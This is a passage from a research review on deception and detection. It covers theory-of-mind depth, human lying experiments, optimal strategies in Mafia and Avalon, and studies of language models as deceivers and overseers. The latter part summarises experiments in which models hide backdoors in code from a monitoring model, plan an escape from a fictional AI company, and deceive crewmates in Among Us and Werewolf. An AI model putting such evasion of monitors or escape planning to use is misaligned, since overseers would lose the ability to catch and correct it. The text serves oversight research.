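In the simulated shop from the first section, a level-2 seller ignores a buyer who fetches a nearby apple, because a bluffing buyer would do this whatever its tastes. Alon and colleagues used mutual information to measure how much the buyer's choice reveals. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about the buyer's tastes. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

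A simplified version without random choices shows how much information the seller can lose. If both fruits are 5 steps away, a naive buyer takes the one it prefers, which gives the seller one bit of information. If the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, a naive buyer takes the apple unless the orange is worth more than 9 to it. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, it takes the orange 10% of the time. Choosing the apple reveals 0.15 bits and choosing the orange reveals 3.3, for an average of 0.47. A bluffing buyer always takes the apple here, so its choice reveals nothing.

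The seller therefore loses nothing by ignoring a bluffer's choice of an apple, because the bluffer has already removed the information from it. If the buyer was naive after all, the seller loses 0.15 bits of information. False suspicion does little harm here, unlike the level-2 receiver's mistake about threshold senders. The seller's main loss is the occasional choice of a distant orange, which would have revealed a strong preference.

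The layout of the shop matters as much as the seller's depth of modelling. Buyers hide their tastes best when one fruit is close, because they then give up little by bluffing. Alon and colleagues suggest studying sellers that can choose the layout. An overseer could similarly test agents in situations where they would have to give up a lot to bluff, and learn from their choices without modelling another layer.

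The level-3 buyer found only small ruses, mostly when the fruits were about equally far away, and otherwise behaved much like the level-1 buyer. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of deeper modelling level off, at least in games like this one.

### The race for depth

If a detector adds a layer of modelling, deceivers have a reason to add one too. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulated this in populations of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level higher than the deceivers to dominate them, so the dominant strategy kept changing in a cycle. Population size and the agents' ability to learn from one another also affected which strategies dominated.

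Alon contrasts this arms race with his finding that deeper modelling can harm the agent doing it. He links that finding to earlier work by Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi on the limits of theory of mind as a defence. Alon's finding is compatible with the arms race, because an investigator one level above the deceivers can beat them and still misjudge simpler agents. The investigator's overall success therefore depends on which agents it meets.

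The race may also slow because later layers add little. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents in four competitive games. A level-0 agent predicts its opponent's moves from her past moves, without attributing beliefs or goals to her. A level-1 agent also predicts her move from what it would do in her place, and each higher level adds another prediction.

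One of the games was rock–paper–scissors, where three actions leave little room for depth. A player who expects rock plays paper, one who foresees this plays scissors, and one who foresees that plays rock, the action the first player expected. De Weerd and colleagues therefore added a version with five actions, each beaten by one other, and another in which each action was beaten by two. In the fourth game, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one per round. The higher token wins the round, and nobody can use a token twice.

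The pattern was similar in all four games. Level-1 and level-2 agents clearly beat opponents one level below them, but level 3 added little. In the bidding game, where de Weerd and colleagues ran 6.5 million simulated games for each pairing, level-3 agents scored close to zero against level-2 agents. The best possible score was 3, for winning four rounds and losing one. A fourth level helped only in special circumstances.

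Over-mentalizing is unlikely to explain this, because these agents compared each level's predictions with what the opponent did and could ignore the deeper ones. They had little left to gain from deeper modelling, while each extra layer in an I-POMDP still multiplies the computation required. The agents in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) stop at second-order theory of mind, partly because earlier work had found limited benefit in going deeper.

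The benefit of depth also depends on how familiar the situation is. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) simulated a trading game in which two players compete to swap coloured chips with a third, who accepts the better offer or neither. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, theory of mind brought little benefit, because agents could learn directly which offers succeeded. When these changed every game, agents with theory of mind scored higher. By the same logic, an overseer may need only good records to watch an agent do one routine job, but has more reason to model the agent's beliefs if the agent keeps facing new tasks.

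Evolutionary models give another reason why depth might stop growing. In the model from *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020), deeper reasoning is costly but sometimes lets an individual deceive a shallower opponent about its preferences and intentions. Under mild assumptions, an outcome that is best for the players as a group is stable if and only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Raising this cost can therefore protect cooperation without a contest over depth. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) studied a game in which players repeatedly choose between cashing in and continuing in the hope of a larger gain. Limited reasoning flourished under natural selection, provided that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and that larger future gains tempted them to continue.

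### People as liars and detectives

Oey, Schachner and Vul, in *Designing good deception*, tested people in a game with a box of red and blue marbles. One player secretly draws ten marbles and reports how many are red. The other player accepts the report or challenges it. A report of *k* red marbles leads to these payoffs:

| | Reporter | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Report accepted | *k* | 10 − *k* |
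| True report challenged | *k* | −*k* |
| False report challenged | −*k* | *k* |

The researchers told players to win by as many points as possible. With these payoffs, challenging a report of *k* is worthwhile if the probability that it is a lie is above 2.5/*k*. The threshold is 50% for a report of 5, 31% for 8, and 25% for 10. A report of 2 is never worth challenging.

In the first experiment, 193 students played 40 rounds against a computer program, alternating between reporter and challenger. The box held equal numbers of red and blue marbles. As reporters, the students overstated low draws but mostly stopped doing so when they drew at least five red marbles, the average number. As challengers, they grew more suspicious as the reported number rose. Someone who judged reports only by their rarity would have been equally suspicious of 1 and 9, because each comes up about 1% of the time.

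The students evidently considered the reporter's motive. That requires only one layer of modelling, since nobody gains by claiming too few red marbles. Oey and colleagues also built a model with recursive reasoning, but it made much the same predictions as a model that already knew how the program played. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many layers people used.

A second experiment, with 71 students, removed feedback so that they couldn't learn the program's habits, and set the share of red marbles at 20%, 50% or 80%. The models that included reasoning about the opponent again fitted better than the one that didn't. In a later paper, *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) found that people adapted their lies to what their audience believed about the box, even when they knew those beliefs were wrong. Oey and colleagues also point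 out that recursive reasoning between opponents often fails to settle on an answer and may cycle between answers. Their model avoids this by having each player expect a mixture of shallower and deeper opponents.

People seem to find it harder to reason about physical evidence that someone may have planted. In an experiment from *Leave a trace*, by Teo, Wu and colleagues, 100 participants drew a route for a flatmate who fetches a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back. Half drew it for a flatmate who was simply fetching a snack, and half for one who was stealing it and wanted to avoid suspicion. The thieves' return routes were on average 2.15 tiles longer (95% interval 1.36 to 2.95), as they wandered around the kitchen to avoid dropping crumbs in an incriminating spot.

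Another 100 participants then saw the crumbs in 27 scenes and judged which of two flatmates had taken the snack. Those who knew that the culprit might be trying to mislead them were about 10 points less certain, on a scale where 0 meant "uncertain".

Teo and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with the extra layer of reasoning, but lower certainty can also be the right response. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally suspect at first, and crumbs by Ann's door are four times as likely if Ann is the culprit as if Bob is. The crumbs then make it 80% likely that Ann did it. If a culprit might take a detour to frame the other, the crumbs may be only 1.5 times as likely if Ann is guilty, and the probability falls to 60%. The researchers' recursive model also gave less certain judgments when suspects might be deceptive.

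The detectives may not even have simulated the suspects' plans. A simple formula based on how far each flatmate was from the fridge and from the crumbs fitted the suspicious detectives' judgements better than the recursive model did, even after a penalty for the formula's extra parameters. The participants might have reasoned more deeply if mistakes had had consequences for them.

### When most accusations are wrong

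Suppose 1% of agents are deceivers, and a detector catches 90% of them but also accuses 5% of honest agents. Among 10,000 agents, it catches 90 of the 100 deceivers and accuses 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 585 accusations, or about 15%, are correct. In the marble game, that would be too low to justify challenging even a report of 10.

Whether another layer of modelling would help depends on which errors it changes:

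| Deceivers caught | Honest agents accused | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 99% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |

Catching every deceiver makes accusations only slightly more reliable, while reducing false alarms to 1% helps far more. If an extra layer of modelling catches almost all deceivers but flags twice as many honest agents, accusations become less reliable than before. Shallow modelling doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate either, since the anomaly alarm that Alon and colleagues tested can be oversensitive without any deep modelling.

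A second check on the accused agents can help more than a deeper first one. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it confirms 81 of the 90 deceivers and about 25 of the 495 honest agents, so about 77% of the remaining accusations are correct. However, 19 deceivers in 100 now escape instead of 10. Two detectors that model the agent the same way would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as an audit of what the agent did.

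## Avalon and Mafia: finding hidden opponents in a group

Most detectors in the previous sections faced a single suspect. In a group, honest agents can work together to find the deceivers, but they don't know whom to work with, and the deceivers can pretend to help. This happens in party games such as Mafia and Avalon, where a small team whose members know one another hides among a larger team whose members mostly know only their own roles.

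### Voting at random

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, each round has a day and a night. During the day, all the players vote to eliminate one player, then learn which side that player was on. At night, the mafia secretly chooses a citizen to eliminate. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia, and the mafia wins if it outlasts the citizens.

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) worked out the best strategies for players who give nothing away through tone or expression. All the players announce a whole number at the same moment. They divide the sum by the number of players, and the remainder determines whom they vote out. If even one honest player picks a number at random, the result is random, so the mafia can't steer it. The mafia also can't outvote the citizens while the citizens are the majority.

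No cleverer strategy does better, because mafia members can always behave by day exactly as citizens would. This leaves no difference in behaviour for a citizen to detect, however deeply they model the mafia's beliefs.

The day vote removes mafia members only in proportion to their share of the group, and the mafia kills only citizens at night, so the mafia shrinks more slowly than the group. Migdał (2010) derived a formula for this in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*. When the group has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size, about a tenth of the mafia is left on average, so a mafia of 67 among 10,000 players has about 7 members left when 100 players remain.

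As a result, the size of the mafia needed for an even chance of winning grows only with the square root of the group's size. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, it was about 0.643 times the square root, or 6 players in 100 and 64 in 10,000. Migdał's exact formula gives a mafia of 6 in 100 a 46% chance of winning and a mafia of 7 a 53% chance. In a group of 10,000, it gives an even chance to a mafia of about 67, which is less than 1% of the players.

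Adding a citizen can help the mafia. With 6 mafia members, going from 100 players to 101 raises the mafia's chance of winning from 46% to 60%. The extra citizen makes each day vote less likely to eliminate a mafia member, without giving the group another vote.

How often the citizens can act matters more. If there were two nights for every day, the mafia would need only about the cube root of the group's size, or roughly 20 players in 10,000. Braverman and colleagues conjectured this rule, and *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) gave bounds that support it.

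### What one detective changes

Some versions of the game include a detective, a citizen who learns the true side of one player each night. Suppose there are 100 mafia members among 10,000 players. Without a detective, the mafia would win about 69% of the time. Braverman and colleagues' strategy for the citizens has three stages:

1. For 1,000 rounds, the detective checks players at random and says nothing, while the group goes on voting at random. About 8,000 players then remain, including roughly 90 mafia members and 790 citizens whom the detective has cleared.
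2. The detective sends the cleared citizens an encrypted list of their names and asks the group to vote her out, which confirms that she was telling the truth.
3. The cleared citizens choose each day's target from outside their list and impose it through a secret ballot. The mafia can't tell who they are.

The detective has at most a 20% chance of dying too early, and Braverman and colleagues bound the mafia's overall chance of winning at about 40%. Knowing who is honest helps the citizens more than knowing who is in the mafia. A detective who only exposed mafia members would probably find about half of them before dying, and the other half could still win. But citizens who know they can trust one another can coordinate in secret, as the mafia does.

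When the citizens have a detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of the group for a comparable chance of winning. Going from 100 players to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of mafia members needed by about 100, compared with 10 when there is no detective. Braverman and colleagues didn't calculate the share that would give the mafia an even chance. Their proof for one detective covers large groups in which fewer than one player in 49 is in the mafia.

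The strategy depends on private messages and secret ballots. Wang (2024) points out in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* that ordinary games don't allow private conversations during the day. If the detective can speak only in public, she can wait until she has cleared more than half of the surviving players and then read out their names. For mafias of up to one player in 72, Braverman and colleagues could guarantee only about a 1% chance that she lives long enough to do this.

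Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, found the first provably optimal strategy for a game with a detective, though only against a single mafia member. Everyone first sends an anonymous message claiming to be a citizen or the detective. If the mafia member claims to be the detective, there are two such claims and everyone else must be honest, so the group can vote out both claimants if it has time for two votes. If the mafia member claims to be a citizen, the one detective message is genuine. It contains the names of all the other players in random order, encrypted so that no player can read them alone. The group reveals one name at a time and votes out players from the top of the list, while the detective checks them from the bottom. The group never wastes a vote on the detective or on anyone she has cleared, and the mafia member never learns who she is.

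With 100 players, this cuts the mafia's chance of winning from about 16% to 1.5% under Brand's rules, which favor the mafia slightly more than Migdał's do. A larger mafia could make both claims at once, and nobody knows the best strategy against it.

### A strategy the deceivers may know

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such games. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the majority chooses the joint strategy that gives it the best result against a minority that knows this strategy and responds as well as possible. The majority doesn't need to guess how deeply the minority reasons, because it has prepared for the best response.

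The minority's advantage depends on which side commits to a strategy first. If the minority had to commit first, the majority could agree on a long password and expose anyone who failed to say it. Carminati and colleagues proved that in this case, if players can send private messages, hidden roles give the minority no advantage.

Even a little shared information can have the same effect. Suppose three players each receive a card, two marked "loyal" and one marked "traitor", then elect one player, and the loyal side wins if that player is loyal. The traitor can pretend to be loyal, so the loyal players win at most two times in three. Now suppose the loyal cards are marked "loyal A" and "loyal B". Everyone announces a card, and the group elects someone whose announcement nobody else has made. If the traitor says "loyal A", the group elects the real holder of "loyal B". The loyal players now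 always win, although no player reasons more deeply about the others.

To find the majority's best strategy, Carminati and colleagues first add a mediator, a trusted party that is always on the majority's side. All players privately report what they know, and the mediator privately tells each one what to do. Honest players tell the truth and obey. Deceivers can lie, but only by giving reports that an honest player could have given, since any other report would expose them.

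If the deceivers also act as one coordinated adversary, the game reduces to a contest between two players, the mediator and the adversary, which standard algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A game with 1,000 positions and two deceivers becomes a contest with at most a billion positions. The size of the contest grows exponentially with the number of deceivers, but solving it doesn't require modelling beliefs about beliefs.

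The majority also does not need a real mediator. If more than half of the players are honest and they can exchange private messages, the players can jointly run the mediator's program using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets a group calculate a result from everyone's private information without revealing that information.

### Public and private messages

Another example from Carminati and colleagues shows how much private messages can help the majority. Five players, one of them a deceiver, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The majority wins only if all five choices match. If all messages are public, the deceiver can work out which number the others are more likely to choose and play the opposite. The majority then wins 1 game in 16, no more than if everyone chose at random.

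With private messages, the mediator can pick at random from 12 patterns (all 0s, all 1s, and the ten in which one player's number differs from the rest) and tell each player only their own number. A deceiver who receives a 0 can't tell whether the others all have 0, which calls for a 1, or all have 1, which calls for a 0. The majority therefore wins 1 game in 6. With ten players, private messages raise the majority's chance of winning from 1 in 512 to 1 in 11.

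The rules of communication also determine how hard it is to calculate the majority's best result. The table covers games with a fixed number of players, fewer than half of them deceivers:

| Messages | Deceivers act as one | Deceivers act separately |
|---|---|---|
| Private and public | polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Public only | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| None | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer can be checked quickly, whereas for NP it is the "yes" answer. Σ₂ᵖ contains both classes, and a typical problem in it is to decide whether one side has a choice that works against every reply.

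The problem is harder when the deceivers are separate agents than when they act as one. To evaluate a strategy, the majority has to know the deceivers' best response, which is difficult to compute when they must coordinate without sharing everything they know. An overseer can avoid this difficulty by assuming that the deceivers act as a single agent. Any error this assumption introduces will make the strategy look worse than it is.

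The middle row may matter less for real AI agents, because Carminati and colleagues assume that deceivers have unlimited computing power and can break any public-key encryption. Against deceivers with ordinary computers, honest agents can create private channels by encrypting their public messages.

### Solving Avalon

In The Resistance, the basic version of Avalon, two spies hide among five or six players. The players choose teams for up to five missions, and a spy on a team can secretly make the mission fail. The loyal players need three successful missions to win. Avalon adds special roles. Merlin is a loyal player who knows who the spies are, but the spies can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. Mordred is a spy hidden from Merlin. Percival is a loyal player who sees Merlin and a spy called Morgana but can't tell which is which.

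A five-player game has at least 10^56 situations that a player could face. Carminati and colleagues reduced this enormously without changing the result. For example, the mediator can choose every team, because the spies don't have enough votes to stop it. The spies also gain nothing from extra coordination in games of this size, so the efficient method applies. The table shows how often the loyal players win if both sides play perfectly, and how many possible endings the reduced games have:

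| Special roles | Five players | Endings | Six players | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 5,900 | 33.3% | 1.4 million |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 15,000 | 75.0% | 600,000 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 41.0% | 490,000 | 52.5% | 180 million |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 27.8% | 90,000 | 29.1% | 28 million |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 55.8% | 2.4 million | not solved | unknown |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the largest game has only 26 million endings. The program found a close approximate solution to it in under ten minutes, while exact solutions took up to tens of hours. The program also reproduced Paul Christiano's results for the first two rows, which he had already worked out by hand.

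With five players and no special roles, there are ten possible loyal teams of three, and the game effectively gives the mediator three guesses, so the loyal players win 30% of the time. If Merlin can see both spies, Merlin privately tells the mediator who they are. The loyal players then always complete their missions and lose only if the spies guess which of the three is Merlin. The spies have learned nothing about Merlin, so they guess wrong two times in three. In a real game, Merlin has to give hints in public, where the spies also hear them.

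With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about the spies, but the loyal players still win 27.8% of the time, more than the 30% × 2/3 = 20% one might expect. Merlin's card helps because it lets the mediator identify one loyal player. If only player A claims to be Merlin, the mediator sends A on every mission. That leaves six possible loyal teams instead of ten, so three guesses succeed half the time. The spies can then guess Merlin correctly with probability 1/3 if the first team was right and 1/2 otherwise, so the loyal players win 1/6 × 2/3 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 5/18 of games. False claims to be Merlin don't help the spies.

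### What a group of AI agents would need

An honest majority is the most doubtful requirement for AI agents. If each of nine agents independently has a 10% chance of being deceptive, deceivers form a majority in fewer than one in 1,000 groups. But if the nine are copies of one model and share its flaws, they are either all deceptive or all honest, and the figure rises to one in ten.

Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that different models aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more if the models are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured an average error correlation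 of 0.25 across 15 open-weight models. Deliberate deception may follow a different pattern, but shared training could plausibly make it correlated across models too.

The agents also have to follow the agreed procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to settle on one number, with no deceivers present and nothing at stake. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts. For the better of the two models, just mentioning that deceivers might be present lowered the success rate from 75% to 59%. This obstacle looks easier to remove than shared flaws, because both models were small and agents could leave the cryptography to ordinary software.

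The theory also assumes that honest players agree on a strategy beforehand. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that language models playing a similar hidden-role game didn't discover a good joint strategy by themselves. A developer could supply one, and it wouldn't have to be secret.

Mafia players also know how many opponents there are, and the detective's answers are always correct. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the number of compromised agents can change as an attack spreads. A real audit can mistakenly clear a deceiver, who would then join the trusted group and learn its plans. Self-reports are even less reliable. According to *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), one existing method favours the answers of agents that say they are confident, which a deceiver can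 easily do. Removing agents at random would also be a poor policy outside a game, since most of those removed would be honest.

Private messages help honest agents coordinate, but they also hide what the agents are doing from a human overseer, and private events greatly increase the computation needed to track who believes what. The overseer could instead act as the mediator, collecting each agent's report and sending back instructions. The overseer would then see every message and wouldn't need an honest majority to run the cryptography, although the instructions would still achieve less as the number of deceivers grew.

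## Language models as deceivers and detectors

Language models play Mafia and similar games by talking, usually without the random votes and encrypted lists of the previous section. Researchers use these games to compare models' skill at deceiving with their skill at detecting deception, and to find out which improves faster as models become more capable.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models in four games. In each game, a "Houdini" tried to deceive or escape, and a "Guard" tried to stop it. In Mafia, the Houdini was the only mafia member, and the Guards were five villagers with no detective. Each day, every surviving player spoke three times before the vote. The mafia member won if only one villager was left.

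Engels and colleagues had models play against one another in both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and depend only on who beats whom. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how the ratings in each role changed with general ability.

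In Mafia, both ratings rose roughly linearly, with a steeper slope for Guards. The pattern differed in the other games. In Debate, two models argued opposite answers to a question and the Guard judged who was right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hid a fault in a program and the Guard inspected the code. In Wargames, one model planned an escape from a fictional AI company, another tried to prevent it, and a third decided what happened.

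| Game | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Predicted success of a Guard 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises | rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Even in Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis weren't better at hiding backdoors. They wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than working ones from less capable models.

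### When the overseer is weaker

In Mafia, detection skill rises faster with general ability than deception skill does, yet a detector with less general ability than the deceiver nearly always loses. The faster rise helps a detector only if it improves along with the deceiver. Suppose each point of general ability adds 2 points to a model's rating as a Guard (the detector) and 1 point to its rating as a Houdini (the deceiver). If both players gain 100 points of general ability, the Guard's rating rises by 100 points more than the Houdini's. But a Guard with 400 points less general ability than the Houdini is rated 800 points lower than a Guard that matches the Houdini's ability.

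The percentages in the table already assume what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. The table gives the result for the best number of steps.

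Extra steps can help or hurt. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that the gap in general ability is 400 points. If the game favours Guards enough to give the weak Guard an even chance against the strong Houdini, then splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%. If the weak Guard's game rating is instead 400 points below the strong Houdini's, the Guard succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

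These predictions are uncertain. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of only 274 points, so predicting results for a gap of 400 requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The Mafia prediction is also lower than random voting would suggest. If the villagers could use the random vote from the previous section, they would have a 1/6 chance of eliminating the mafia member on the first day and, if they failed, a 1/4 chance on the second. That gives them a 37.5% chance of winning against any opponent, and a better one if the game starts at night. Either the weak villagers would do worse by discussing than by voting at random, or the fitted line keeps falling where the real success rate would level off. In Debate, 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

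Engels and colleagues mention other limitations. They tested only one setup of Mafia, and the trends could change with different numbers of mafia members, extra roles or villagers of mixed ability. Their debaters always opposed each other, whereas advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than what models can do. The experiments also date from early 2025, so all the models are now old.

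### The opposite result in Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a text version of a video game. Five crewmates do small tasks on a map, while two impostors pretend to do the same and secretly kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. The researchers gave the models only the rules, without examples of how to lie.

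Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models and gave each model a "Deception Elo" for its results as an impostor and a "Detection Elo" for its results as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elos than the others, but smaller models without reasoning training were about as good as them at detection. They concluded that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

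An impostor's rating rose when its side won and fell when its side lost. The Elo calculation used the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's rating. Under the Elo formula above, an impostor rated 100 points higher than that average should win about 64% of its games.

At least three differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- **Training.** The Among Us study found its trend in reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding them for solving tasks. Engels and colleagues tested no such models, so they couldn't have found it.
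- **Teams.** Engels and colleagues matched one Guard model against one Houdini model, so a better Guard model improved all the villagers. In the main Among Us experiment, different models shared a team. If a team is as strong as its average member, a model that is 100 points better than the rest adds 50 points to a pair of impostors but only 20 to a crew of five. This would make models look more alike as detectors than they are.
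- **Ways to win.** In the Mafia game, players can affect the result only by talking, voting and choosing whom to kill. In Among Us, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. Impostors can win by moving and killing efficiently, or by surviving until time runs out.

The mixed teams can't be the whole explanation, because in another 400 games between only two models, Llama 3.3 70B did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. However, both sides could still win these games without detecting or deceiving anyone.

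### Measuring beliefs instead of wins

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tried to separate deception from other ways of winning a version of Among Us. Before and after each discussion, every player gave the probability that each other player was an impostor. A crewmate's detection score was 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities. An impostor's deception score was the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it during the discussion.

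Mirakhor tested 21 models in 8,718 games. In games between different models, ratings based on wins were a fairly good guide to detection but not to deception. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated with its detection score at 0.81, while its rating as an impostor correlated with its deception score at only 0.22. Impostor ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a combined measure of kills and survival. Two other rating systems gave similar results for impostors but lowered the correlation for detection to between 0.4 and 0.5.

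A high Deception Elo may partly reflect good timing, which weakens the claim that frontier models had become better deceivers. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 1,100 games of Among Us, found that deception rarely improved a model's chance of winning. The models usually deceived through vague or evasive statements rather than outright lies.

The table shows some of Mirakhor's results for models playing against copies of themselves:

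| Model | Detection score | Games won as impostor | Average rise in suspicion of the impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.857 | 13% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.836 | 20% | 15.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 37% | 2.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.777 | 35% | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 | 60% | 2.3 points |

On average, each of the 21 models was under more suspicion after meetings than before. Mirakhor overstates both claims in concluding that models have solved detection but can't yet deceive.

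The deception score covers the whole meeting, including what other players reveal. If a crewmate's suspicion of an impostor rises from 25% to 40%, but would have risen to 60% had the impostor said nothing, the score counts the meeting as a failure even though speaking helped the impostor. Mirakhor's program also compared players' claims about their movements with the game's records and alerted listeners when it found a lie. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these models would deceive someone who couldn't check their claims.

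Detection is harder than it appears from the scores, because a player who knows only the number of impostors can also score well. With two impostors and four crewmates, a crewmate who gives each of the other five players a 40% chance of being an impostor scores 0.76, while the models averaged 0.749. With two impostors and five crewmates, the same strategy scores 0.778, and the models averaged 0.776. The models clearly beat this strategy only when there was a single impostor.

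Each model played against itself, so Llama's impostors won often partly because Llama's crewmates were bad at finding them. The apparent pattern in the table, that good detectors make poor impostors, may therefore be partly a result of how the models were paired.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had different models play together in about 31,000 games of Werewolf, each with eight players, two of them werewolves. They statistically estimated each model's contribution in each role, adjusting for the luck of role assignment. The Gemini 3 models did well both as werewolves and on the villagers' side, whereas GPT-5 mini did poorly in every role. A model can therefore be good at both deceiving and detecting, although these estimates are based on wins, which don't measure either skill directly.

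### Clues in speech

Models reveal some information through how they talk. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements by 12 models in Chinese-language games of Werewolf. Werewolves expressed both certainty and uncertainty more often than ordinary villagers did. Five language models acting as judges were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time.

But these clues may come from having a secret rather than from lying. When Cui and colleagues told six models that they were werewolves but asked them to speak with a villager's goal, the models' statements still became more certain and more emotionally intense. The researchers also did not check which statements in the games were true. A detector that relied on these clues could wrongly flag honest agents that know more than others do.

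Evidence from events is often more useful. In Avalon, players learn about the other side by seeing which missions fail. *AVCORP* (2026) tested detectors after each round and found that all did worse in the first round, when no mission results were available, than in the third. One detector based on Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 0.22 in the first round and 0.59 in the third. The F1 score combines how many deceivers a detector finds with how often its accusations are right.

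A model can also win these games by following a simple rule, such as voting for whoever looks most suspicious. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, tested this by adding a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and therefore wants to look suspicious. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without a Jester, but only 35% of games with one. Even an ideal player couldn't always tell a Jester from a werewolf, so part of this drop is unavoidable. The werewolves' mistakes are more revealing, because a werewolf knows who its partner is and should realise that another player who looks very suspicious might be the Jester. But in most games, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day, which made them lose.

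### How many layers models can follow

Tests of nested beliefs have often overstated how many layers a model can follow. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each knows the others are watching. The question "where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but anyone who knows where the cake went can answer it.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events a question depends on. Suppose Amy and Ben see a cake go into the fridge, then Ben leaves and Amy sees it move to a shelf. Where Amy thinks the cake is depends on the second event, but where she thinks Ben thinks it is depends on the first. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is has two layers of belief, and its effective order is 2 because a different event settles each layer. In general, the effective order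 is the number of different events that settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, and so on through the layers of the question.

By this measure, only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in an earlier benchmark, Hi-ToM, really had four layers. A model could get 85% of the 120 right by answering a shallower question or naming the object's real location.

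You and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they asked the models directly. First order means one layer of belief, as in "where does Amy think the cake is?":

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
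| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

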